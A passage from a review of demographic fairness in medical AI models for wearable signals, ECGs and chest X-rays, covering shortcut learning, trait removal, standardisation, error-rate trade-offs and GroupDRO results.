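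The same probe worked in other populations without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.969 in China, 0.988 among older people in England and 0.976 in the United States. The correlation between predicted and actual age ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across the four studies. A single day of movement was enough to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.995.

Erturk and colleagues found much the same in Apple Watch data. Their model of weekly behaviour predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.999 and age with an average error of 3.67 years. A PPG model had an AUROC of 0.997 for sex and an average error of 2.89 years for age. They acknowledge that the behavioural result may be partly circular, because the watch uses age and sex to calculate some of the measures. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that a combined PPG and ECG model predicts age and gender from hospital recordings better than other foundation models do.

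Developers sometimes select models for their ability to predict demographic traits. Erturk and colleagues chose between candidate designs by how well each predicted age, because age is related to many health conditions. This is a sensible quick check of whether a model has learned anything about the body, but it favours models that encode age strongly.

Contrastive pretraining may also encourage models to use demographic traits as shortcuts. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model to match pairs of 15-second windows from the same person. Sex does not change from one window to the next, and age barely does, so both help the model tell people apart.

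Models can also learn to predict sex without contrastive training. Wang and colleagues compared pretraining methods on 10,000 people, using F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, to score how well the models predicted sex. Masked reconstruction alone scored 0.891, and the best version with a contrastive task scored 0.903. Doubling the model's size raised the score more, to 0.930.

The evidence from SensorFM is less direct. Narayanswamy and colleagues measured how much its predictions improved when they added demographic data. On 33 of 35 tasks, the largest version gained less than smaller versions and supervised baselines did. They suggest that the model may have learned demographic traits implicitly during large-scale pretraining. This is plausible, but a more accurate model would probably gain less from any extra information because it has less room to improve. Demographic data still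 improved SensorFM's predictions on 22 of 30 tasks, though often modestly.

Demographic traits also correlate with diagnoses in signal data. *Prospects for AI-Enhanced ECG as a Unified Screening Tool* (2023) reports that, in emergency patients, age had correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 with several diagnoses, including heart failure, atrial fibrillation and dementia. The researchers warn that their ECG model could have exploited these correlations.

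### From recognizing race to proving use

The debate about shortcuts began in medical imaging. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that deep learning models can predict a patient's self-reported race from images, which clinicians cannot do (discussed in Askari and Golnari, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, 2026). It was also hard to tell which part of an image the models relied on.

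*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a foundation model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. Predictions of these traits from the model's representations were more accurate than the radiologists' judgments.

Many researchers worried that models would use this information when predicting disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that it was unclear how to establish whether a model does so. A representation contains hundreds of numbers. A probe for sex finds the combination of them that best separates women from men, but the disease predictor may use a different combination that is only weakly related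 to sex. High accuracy at predicting sex therefore shows that the model could use sex as a shortcut, but does not establish that it does.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, compared how strongly disease models encoded age, race and sex with the size of the models' underdiagnosis gaps. They concluded that encoding leads to gaps, but acknowledged that a model may encode a trait without using it. A relation between encoding and the gaps is suggestive but could have another cause. Age, for example, may be easy to see in an image and also make a disease harder to diagnose.

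Askari and Golnari cite the 2024 published version of the same project for the finding that a model can be fair at one hospital and unfair at another. This can happen even after a developer has adjusted the model to be fair at the first hospital, because hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and the links between traits and diagnoses.

### Removing a trait to see whether the model needs it

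Recent studies test whether a model uses a trait by removing that trait from the model's representation and measuring how the predictions change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They examined 24 traits and illnesses, ten X-ray findings and six frozen models.

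For each trait, they used linear regression to estimate its effect on each number in the representation. They then subtracted that effect, retrained the classifier for the finding and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

| Trait | AUROC for predicting the trait | Loss of AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

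The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it barely changed performance. Removing age, which they also encoded strongly, lowered performance by 0.012. The odds ratio between the trait and the finding was the best predictor of the loss, explaining about half of the variation. This fits the two-by-two example, where knowing the group helps only because the disease is more common in one group.

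Kim and colleagues found that removing traits did not make the models fairer by their main measure. The average AUROC gap between race groups was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together reduced overall AUROC by 0.026 and left the gaps by sex and age almost unchanged.

Askari and Golnari got a different result with another X-ray collection, CheXpert. They removed sex, race and age together from the representations of two frozen models, BiomedCLIP and the X-ray specialist RAD-DINO, then trained small neural networks on what was left. The difference in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

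The two studies used different data and classifiers, but their choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues looked for a change in AUROC gaps, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a fixed threshold. In the invented example, using group membership to make predictions creates a large gap in sensitivity but leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged. In CheXpert, Bernhardt and colleagues had found "no finding" labels to be much more common among younger women, so a model that can't detect age as easily is less able to use youth as a sign of health.

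Removal did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over was 2.7 points lower than the largest age group's before removal and 3.5 points higher afterward. The estimates come from only three training runs.

Both studies removed only linear information about each trait. After Kim and colleagues removed this information for sex, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so a more flexible classifier might still use it. Removing a trait can also remove real signs of disease. Age and heart failure both change how the heart and lungs look, so if AUROC falls after age is removed, we cannot tell whether the model had been using age itself or those changes.

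Another test varies how strongly a model encodes the trait. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown and colleagues (2022) added a second output that predicts a demographic trait. By changing how that output influences training, they produced similar models that encode the trait more or less strongly. If the gap between groups rises and falls with the encoding, the models are probably using the trait. The test can detect a shortcut, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

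Researchers can also change how strongly a demographic trait is linked to the label in the training data, without changing how the model encodes the trait. *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) did this with models trained to predict race from heart ultrasound videos. The more strongly race was linked to sex in the training set, the more the models relied on sex to predict race. This is good evidence that a model will use a shortcut when the data contain one.

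### When using age or sex is correct

The main objection to calling all use of demographic traits a shortcut is that age and sex are real risk factors. Atrial fibrillation, for example, is more common in older people, and a doctor who ignored a patient's age would make worse decisions. Brown and colleagues accept that age may help predict disease, which makes it hard to separate a shortcut from proper use. They are more suspicious when a model uses a trait that has no known link to the disease or that is a social category.

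The invented example partly supports the objection. On the 2,000 people in the table, the model that uses the group makes about 209 errors and the model that ignores it makes about 224. But if a hospital used both models on 2,000 people with a disease rate of 20% in each group, the model that uses the group would make about 240 errors, and the other would still make about 224. So using the group is correct only if the difference in rates is real and also holds where the model will be used. The difference may instead come from how a study recruited its patients, or from doctors missing more cases in one group.

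Even where the difference is real, the model that uses group membership makes fewer errors overall but misses more cases in group B, which has the lower disease rate. It misses 54 of that group's 100 cases, compared with 38 for the model that ignores group membership. Accuracy measures cannot determine whether fewer total errors justify the additional missed cases, so someone has to make that judgment.

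A doctor already knows a patient's age and sex, so a watch that warns older men about their hearts mainly because of these traits adds little, even if its warnings are statistically correct.

### When hiding the trait can help

A developer who doesn't want a model to use a trait can try to hide it in the model's representation of the data. The trait can be hidden across the whole population or among people with the same diagnosis. But when the trait and the diagnosis are linked, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no linear predictor can do both and still separate ill people from healthy ones on average.

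The two-by-two example shows why. Suppose a risk score averages 0.8 for ill people and 0.2 for healthy people, whichever group they belong to. The score then says nothing about group once the diagnosis is known. But its average is 0.38 in group A and 0.26 in group B, simply because more people in group A are ill. In general,

difference between group averages = difference in disease rates × difference between ill and healthy averages,

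which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To hide the group across the whole population, the developer would have to cancel this difference, for instance by adding 0.12 to every score in group B. Equally ill people would then get different scores depending on their group. The conflict disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the score does not distinguish ill people from healthy ones.

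He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, using a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the trait to hide. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the two are strongly linked. In this dataset, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After they hid the tube across the whole population, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear prediction of a collapsed lung became less accurate. Hiding the tube separately within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy. The study was concerned with privacy, and a chest tube is not a demographic trait, but the proof applies to any trait with two values.

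Hiding a trait therefore makes most sense when it is linked to the diagnosis only by accident in the training data, or when the aim is to treat equally ill people alike. It may also protect against biased labels. In Jones and Glocker's experiments, such labels did significant harm only when a classifier could easily identify the group, as models trained on wearable data can identify sex. Developers can try to hide a trait through adversarial training.

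### What researchers have tested on signal models

Shortcuts are a weak explanation for the gaps in heart-rate error. When a window of signal is noisy, a model could guess the typical heart rate for the wearer's sex, but that would help very little in BUT-PPG, where women's and men's heart rates overlap heavily. Weighting also made Panchumarthi and colleagues' model represent women and men more similarly, but it did not close the gap.

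The shortcut explanation is more plausible for disease prediction. The most common check is to compare a signal model with one that uses only demographic data. SensorFM beat such a model on 24 of 30 tasks, so it had learned something beyond age and sex on most of them. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues started with a model that used age, sex, body-mass index, ethnic background, smoking and alcohol consumption, then added Sensori's representations, which they had fine-tuned on disease data.

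Adding movement data significantly improved AUROC for 52 of 102 conditions and reduced it for three. The gains were largest for disorders that affect movement, such as Parkinson's disease, where AUROC rose by 0.223. Both models included age and sex, so these are unlikely to explain a gain that large. But AUROC improved significantly for only 13 of 35 cardiovascular conditions. For the other 22, a model given movement data alone might still look accurate, largely because it can infer age and sex. Some conditions had as few as 60 cases, so the test may have missed smaller gains.

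This comparison shows whether a representation contains more than demographic information, but not whether a disease predictor built on that representation relies on demographic traits.

Testing within narrow demographic groups comes closer to testing this view, because a model that relied only on age would do little better than chance among people of similar age. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports an AUROC for detecting a weakened heartbeat of 0.912 among people under 50 and 0.939 among those aged 50 to 64, so the model must detect signs of the condition itself. For structural heart disease as a whole, the AUROCs were only 0.683 and 0.691.

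The researchers found similar AUROCs for women and men and concluded that there was no systematic bias by sex. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can have similar AUROCs for both sexes while its sensitivity still differs between them.

The removal test that Kim and colleagues ran on X-rays could also be run on signal models. Sensori's weights are public, and approved researchers can obtain the UK Biobank recordings with each participant's age, sex and diagnoses. They could remove sex from Sensori's representations, retrain the disease predictors and compare sensitivity and false-positive rates for women and men before and after. A smaller gap would suggest that the predictors had been using sex. To find out whether that use was justified, they would also need to check the predicted risks against actual disease rates in each sex, ideally in a second population.

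## The view that groups differ in physiology, illness and behaviour

The same prediction can be harder to make in one group than in another. A model could then be less accurate for one group even if it had clear signals, correct labels and ample data from every group, and had learned no shortcuts. On this view, unequal accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model or its training data is defective. Rebalancing would leave such a gap in place, because giving a group more weight in training does not make the prediction easier in that group.

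Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of this view in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, arguing that even the best possible model may perform worse in one group than in others. This can happen because recordings are noisy or because something missing from the model's inputs affects the outcome more in one group. For example, women's hormone levels fluctuate more than men's, so a diagnosis that depends on hormones will usually be harder in women unless the model has hormone measurements. Older people more often have several illnesses at once, which can complicate the prediction of any one of them.

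Groups can also differ in how much a model learns from their data. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, some of the same researchers found that raising women's share of the brain scans slightly improved accuracy for both sexes, even though the number of men fell. In contrast, Chronos-2's errors on BUT-PPG were lowest for both sexes when the data were mostly male. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more about everyone from a group whose data are less noisy.

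Proponents of this view believe that near-equal performance across demographic groups is possible in most medical applications, but that achieving it may require new kinds of measurement rather than more recordings of the same kind.

### Case mix and standardisation

Differences in behaviour alone can produce a performance gap. If a watch's heart-rate error depends only on whether the wearer is moving, and one group moves more than the other, the two groups will have different average errors.

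| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error at rest (beats per minute) | 4 | 4 |
| Error in motion | 10 | 10 |
| Share of windows recorded at rest | 80% | 50% |
| Average error | 5.2 | 7.0 |

The gap is 1.8 beats per minute, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups in each state. The groups differ only in case mix, the make-up of their recordings. Standardisation removes this difference by calculating each group's error as if both had the same mix. With 65% of windows at rest, both groups have an error of 6.1 beats per minute.

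Standardising both groups to the same mix of rest and motion usually removes only part of a gap. If group B's errors were 5 at rest and 12 in motion, its average would be 8.5 and the gap 3.3. The gap would fall to 1.2 if both groups had group A's mix, and to 1.5 if both had group B's. A study therefore has to state which mix it used, and the remaining gap needs another explanation.

A standardised gap of zero does not prove that the model is sound. The error of 10 in motion might be high because the developer trained on too few recordings of people moving. Reducing that error to 6 would cut the unadjusted gap from 1.8 to 0.6. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that this kind of adjustment cannot distinguish a hard problem from a badly fitted model.

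Differences in which activities people did are a weak explanation for the gap on DaLiA, because all 15 participants did the same activities, though some may have pedalled harder than others. Such differences could matter much more in recordings of daily life, where one person might sit at a desk while another carries boxes.

### Age and illness in ECG models

Most evidence that some groups are harder to diagnose from a heart signal concerns age. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* reports that performance fell steadily with age for most conditions and was similar for women and men, although its AUROCs by age show a less consistent pattern.

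| Condition | Under 50 | 50–64 | 65–74 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened heartbeat | 0.912 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 0.855 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.790 | 0.860 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.773 | 0.845 | 0.773 | 0.621 |
| Widened aorta | 0.823 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.635 |
| Any structural heart disease | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.677 |

None of the five rows shows AUROC falling with each older age group. In four of them, the oldest group has a lower AUROC than the youngest, but the estimates are imprecise. For example, the interval for a weakened heartbeat at 75 and over runs from 0.685 to 0.978. The comparison by sex is also limited, because some subsets had no recorded sex for 41.5% of patients. Despite the title, the recordings came from hospital machines rather than watches.

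A much larger study, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer decline with age. It tested a published 12-lead model on 45,878 patients. The AUROC was 0.773 in patients under 65, 0.751 in those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 in those aged 80 and over. It was slightly higher for women (0.801) than for men (0.778). The AUROC for all patients together was 0.790, higher than in any age group. It can be higher because it also includes comparisons between patients of different ages, and the model can get many of these right by ranking older people, who are ill more often, above younger ones.

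Other ECG models also perform worse in older patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* reports an AUROC for detecting a weakened heartbeat of 0.940 in patients under 65 and 0.884 in those 65 and over. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* cites a valve-disease model with an AUROC of 0.81 at ages 18 to 60 and 0.73 at 81 and over. It treats the difference as bias, but the figures also fit the view that older hearts are harder to read.

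As a mechanism, the single-lead study suggests that atrial fibrillation and delays in electrical conduction become more common with age and hide subtle signs of structural disease. Atrial fibrillation can also leave a model without one of its inputs. Otabor and colleagues' model uses the PR interval, the time a heartbeat's electrical signal takes to pass from the upper to the lower chambers. This interval could not be measured in 15.3% of patients, most often because of atrial fibrillation, and the model received a zero instead.

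Illness can greatly affect a model's performance. *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* cites a model whose AUROC was 0.903 in the general population, 0.826 in people with atrial fibrillation and 0.791 in people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Among people with the block but without a weakened heartbeat, the model raised a false alarm for about 64 in 100. But illness does not always make the task harder. In the study of patients under and over 65, the AUROC was higher in people with diabetes (0.939) than in people without it (0.881).

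Age itself may matter less than the illnesses that become more common with it. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension*, a review of models that detect high pressure in the lung arteries, found that performance was generally consistent across age and sex but varied among patients with some other heart and lung diseases. Researchers could test whether illness explains the age gap by comparing model performance in older and younger patients who have neither atrial fibrillation nor a conduction fault. If the gap closed, those illnesses would be the likely cause.

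Performance gaps may also depend on the type of diagnosis. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, report consistent accuracy across age and sex groups for a model trained and tested on over a million ECGs. Most of its labels describe abnormalities that a cardiologist can see in the ECG itself. Structural heart disease is harder to detect from an ECG because doctors diagnose it by ultrasound, and the ECG contains only indirect signs of the disease.

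### The same gap in 34 models

If models built in very different ways all have the same gap, the cause probably lies in something they share. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) compared 34 image models on 39 tasks, most of which involved diagnosing eye disease. Some models were pretrained on retinal images, others on everyday photographs, tissue slides or chest X-rays, and one was not pretrained. Where the data included age or sex, the accuracy gaps were much the same across models.

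This makes the choice of pretraining an unlikely cause. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, six models had different gaps after the same fine-tuning. But the result does not show that disease is harder to see in some people's eyes, because all 34 models shared the same fine-tuning images, labels and test images. Zoellin and colleagues suspect bias in those datasets rather than biology. The models were more accurate for women, who supplied between 55% and 65% of the data, so having fewer men in the data may have contributed.

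The accuracy gaps may also partly reflect how common each disease is in each group, because a model that labels everyone healthy is right more often in a healthier group.

### Does anatomy explain the sex gap in chest X-rays?

Breasts cast a shadow on a chest X-ray. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), the shadow can hide signs of lung disease from radiologists and make the base of the lungs harder to examine in women. Petersen and colleagues suggested the shadow as a possible reason why models trained only on women's X-rays still did worse for women on some diseases.

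Weng and colleagues tested the breast-tissue explanation by cutting the lower two-fifths off every X-ray, so that only the area above the breasts remained. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them persisted. They also argued that an anatomical cause should put the same sex at a disadvantage in every dataset, whereas the gap for a collapsed lung reversed between the two datasets they studied. They concluded that unknown features of the datasets mattered more than physiology. Two of the four researchers, Petersen and Feragen, had proposed the breast-tissue explanation in print a month earlier.

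The cropping experiment tests only one anatomical explanation, and it cannot show whether breast tissue hides disease in the lower lungs, because it removed much of that area from the images. But later work supports the idea that the datasets matter. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models that detect a collapsed lung did poorly on patients with the condition but no chest drain, and on patients with a drain but not the condition. If ill women have a drain in their X-rays less often than ill men at one hospital and more often at another, the sex gap could reverse without any difference in anatomy.

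Weng and colleagues' argument applies to heart rate too, because which sex had the larger errors in Kataria and colleagues' experiments also depended on the dataset. A physiological cause would have to affect readings from the wrist during movement but not readings from the finger at rest or from patients in intensive care.

### Identical data, different causes

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) explains why a dataset alone cannot settle such questions. A disease may be more common in one group, present differently in that group, or be labelled under different rules. The paper's examples show that each difference can have a legitimate or an unjust cause.

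| Difference between groups | Legitimate cause | Unjust cause |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | The risk of Alzheimer's disease rises with age | Unequal access to skin clinics affects which patients appear in the data |
| How the disease looks | Breast density differs between men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
| How the disease is labelled | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software reads medical reports less accurately in some languages |

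The two causes in the same row can produce data with the same pattern but need different responses. Resampling by group may be appropriate when a difference in how common a disease appears to be is unjust. For biased labels, Jones and colleagues recommend relabelling, and for late referral they know of no general remedy except better data. If the cause is legitimate, ordinary training is appropriate, and hiding a patient's age from the model would make its predictions worse. Where a disease looks different in two groups, a model may not be able to predict it equally well in both, so an accuracy gap alone is weak evidence about the model's quality.

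One suggested test of whether a cause is legitimate is whether the difference would persist in an unbiased setting. Answering that takes medical knowledge and an ethical judgement.

Jones and Glocker later proved that if the test data resemble the training data, a method cannot remove demographic information that the model would have used without losing some information useful for prediction. Pfohl and colleagues analysed six ways in which groups can differ and showed that the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of them. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) similarly argues that methods that force a model to represent groups identically would have to erase real differences in how a disease appears.

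### Why different disease rates produce unequal errors

When a disease is more common in one group, some measures of performance must differ between groups, however good the training data are. One is precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, also called the positive predictive value (PPV). Let p be the share of a group that is ill, TPR the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate. In a group of N people,

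correct alarms = N × p × TPR, and false alarms = N × (1 − p) × FPR.

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct one. Combining these equations gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a developer wants a PPV of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 where 10% are ill, the model finds 80 of 100 cases and raises 80 false alarms among 900 healthy people, a false-positive rate of 8.9%. In a second group of 1,000 where 20% are ill, it finds 160 of 200 cases and raises 160 false alarms among 800 healthy people, a rate of 20%. Lowering that rate to 8.9% while keeping the sensitivity at 0.8 would raise the second group's PPV to 0.69. The two groups can have the same PPV, sensitivity and false-positive rate only if the disease is equally common in both or the model raises no false alarms.

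The same conflict affects calibration. In a calibrated model, the average predicted risk in a group equals p. If the model has equal error rates at every threshold, ill people have the same average score in both groups, a, and so do healthy people, b. Then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p = b/(1 − a + b).

Since a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the model is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier research that also implies a model that fits each group well will be calibrated in each, but will not have equal error rates if disease rates differ.

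*CoAt-Mixer*, for example, trained separate models for men and women to detect left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, from ECGs.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test data with the condition | 6.5% | 23.9% |
| AUROC | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| False-positive rate | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| PPV | 17.3% | 40.9% |

The women's model missed more cases and raised more false alarms among healthy people, but its alarms were more than twice as likely to be correct. If the condition had been as rare in women as in men, the PPV for women would have been about 13%. The women's model was trained on three times as many cases, so its lower AUROC is probably not due to a shortage of cases.

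### The objection to adjusting

Standardisation adjusts for differences in activity, illness and age that unequal care and living conditions help to produce. A person may move more during recording because of a manual job, have more illnesses because nobody treated the first one, or be older at diagnosis because a referral came late. Pfohl and colleagues note that social conditions contribute to differences in health between racial and ethnic groups. Adjusting for activity, illness and age can therefore remove evidence of injustice from the results.

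Suppose a model detects heart disease in 85% of ill people whose high blood pressure is treated and in 65% of those whose high blood pressure is untreated. In group A, 80% of ill people receive treatment. In group B, only 40% do, because they have less access to doctors. The model therefore finds 81% of cases in group A and 73% in group B. Standardising for treatment removes this gap, but the model still misses 27 of every 100 ill people in group B and 19 in group A, so the group with less access to care also benefits less from the model.

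Both results are correct. The standardised result shows that the model works equally well for patients in the same situation, while the unadjusted result shows which patients it will miss. Researchers should choose the comparison that fits their question.

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How well does the model serve each group in practice? | Unadjusted results from people who represent those who will use it |
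| Is it equally accurate for people with the same activity and illnesses? | Results standardised for activity and illness |
| Is a gap between the sexes really a gap between age groups? | Results standardised for age |
| Do different disease rates explain a gap in PPV? | Sensitivity and false-positive rate in each group |
| Does a predicted risk mean the same in each group? | Actual disease rates among people with the same predicted risk |
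| Did unequal care help to cause the gap? | Evidence on access, referral and treatment, which no adjustment can replace |

Pfohl and colleagues standardise by weighting the whole population to match one group on the chosen trait, then comparing the weighted result with that group's actual result. In US census data, differences in the model's inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict high income, but generally not when it was to predict who had public health insurance.

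Adjusting for too much makes the comparison meaningless. Sex is almost perfectly predictable from wearable signals, so a researcher who matched people on the entire signal would be comparing women almost entirely with other women, and the gap would vanish whatever its cause. Matching on a few named traits, such as activity, heart rate and age, avoids this problem and lets readers judge whether each adjustment is reasonable.

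## Whether other methods close the gap, and at whose expense

Rebalancing sets how much each group influences the model before training begins. Other methods respond to errors during training, hide group membership from the model, or adjust its decisions afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can remove the gap that balancing leaves, whether improvements last when the people or the device change, and whether equal performance is the right aim.

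### Whether training can remove what balancing leaves

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. For groups A and B, it minimises

max(L_A, L_B)

instead of the average. Suppose one model has losses of 4 for group A and 10 for group B, and another has losses of 7 and 8. Training with equal weights prefers the model with losses of 4 and 10, because its average is 7 rather than 7.5. GroupDRO prefers the other model, whose worst loss is only 8, even though it is less accurate for group A.

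The best evidence for GroupDRO comes from photographs and text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. At first, ordinary training and GroupDRO both had an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst combination of gender and hair colour. The network could fit almost every training image, so every group's training loss was close to zero and GroupDRO had nothing to correct. The paper then added a strong penalty on large network weights, which stops a network from memorising its training data. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for GroupDRO and 37.8% for ordinary training, while average accuracy was 93.5% and 95.8% respectively.

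The method suited that task because blond hair is as visible on a man as on a woman, so the network could do well for blond men once it stopped using gender as a shortcut. Even with GroupDRO, groups with few examples remained at a disadvantage. In a bird-recognition task, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test images for the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point for the largest.

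For heart rate, Panchumarthi and colleagues used a simpler version. They rescale the groups' losses so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and set each group's total sampling weight to

w = 1 + η × rescaled loss,

where η controls the strength. With two sexes, the rescaled losses are always 0 and 1, whether the errors differ by 0.1 beats per minute or by 10. If η is 1, the sex with the higher loss supplies two-thirds of the training draws. In effect, the method weights past the point of balance and does not ease off as the gap closes, although the favoured sex can change during training.

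They also tested adversarial debiasing, which adds a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict sex from the main model's internal representation. The main model learns to estimate heart rate while keeping the adversary uncertain:

L_total = L_prediction − λH, with H = −Σ p log p.

Here p is the probability the adversary gives to each sex, and λ controls the strength. The uncertainty H is 0.69 when the adversary gives each sex 50%, and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. The paper's formula has a plus sign before λ, which would reward the model for making sex easier to predict. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite aim.

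The table shows the results when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Method | MAE, women | MAE, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.06 | 4.55 | 0.49 |
| DaLiA | GroupDRO | 5.78 | 6.20 | 0.42 |
| DaLiA | Adversarial | 4.93 | 5.80 | 0.87 |
| BUT-PPG | Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.40 | 11.54 | 3.15 |
| BUT-PPG | GroupDRO | 10.79 | 10.96 | 0.18 |
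| BUT-PPG | Adversarial | 8.54 | 11.59 | 3.05 |
| MIMIC | Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.77 | 11.40 | 2.62 |
| MIMIC | GroupDRO | 10.87 | 12.19 | 1.32 |
| MIMIC | Adversarial | 9.23 | 11.69 | 2.46 |

On BUT-PPG, GroupDRO cut the gap between men's and women's error from 3.15 to 0.18 beats per minute. Panchumarthi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, because the overall error rose only from 9.94 to 10.87. But men's error fell by 0.58 while women's rose by 2.39, so about four-fifths of the narrowing came from making the model less accurate for women.

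On MIMIC, GroupDRO halved the gap by raising both sexes' errors, women's more than men's. On DaLiA, both sexes' errors rose by about 1.7 beats per minute, and the gap fell by only 0.07. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the group with the larger error, which was men in all three datasets, so it should at least have helped them. Repeating the same windows of men's data may have led the model to memorise them, or the shifting weights may have made training less stable.

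Adversarial debiasing barely changed the gaps on BUT-PPG and MIMIC and widened the gap on DaLiA. Sex is not a very useful shortcut for predicting heart rate, so hiding it from the model could correct little.

GroupDRO reduced the difference between the model's representations of women and men by only 2.8% and adversarial debiasing by only 0.5%, compared with 13% for inverse-frequency weighting. Yet GroupDRO narrowed the error gap on BUT-PPG far more than weighting did.

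The measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, may also reflect the number of windows more than any difference between the sexes. It compares the similarity of windows from the same sex with that of windows from different sexes, and the same-sex comparisons include each window compared with itself. With 450 windows per sex, these self-comparisons alone would produce a score of 2/450, or 0.0044, if all the other pairs were very dissimilar. The score after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.0045. A 13% fall could therefore simply mean that all the windows had become slightly more alike, whatever the wearer's sex. Recalculating the score with shuffled sex labels would show whether it measures a real difference.

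Hiding sex from a model has more effect when sex predicts the diagnosis. Using 4,367 recordings, Yesmin applied adversarial debiasing to the ECG model for heart attacks and raised its disparate impact from 0.23 to 0.71. The AUROC afterwards was 0.847. The method reverses the adversary's training signal before it reaches the main model, so the main model changes in ways that make sex harder to predict. This clearly changed whom the model flagged, but it may not have changed how many of women's heart attacks the model found.

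Survey data provide stronger evidence that training can close a gap in disease prediction. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. At a single threshold, sensitivity differed by 12.8 percentage points between women and men. Weighting the combinations of sex and diagnosis so that sex no longer predicted diagnosis in the training data cut the difference to 0.9 points. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model classifies correctly, fell from 67.9% to 66.2%.

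Deleting sex from the fitted model worked less well, leaving a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers carried information about sex. These results fit the shortcut explanation, in which a difference in disease rates lowers one group's scores. Training can correct that effect, but heart-rate error has no equivalent cause, which may be why the same kinds of method achieved so little there.

All these methods depend on the developer choosing the right groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was similar for men (0.48) and women (0.46), but when they used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters. The clusters often differed in the angle of the X-ray or in whether the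 patient had tubes or a pacemaker.

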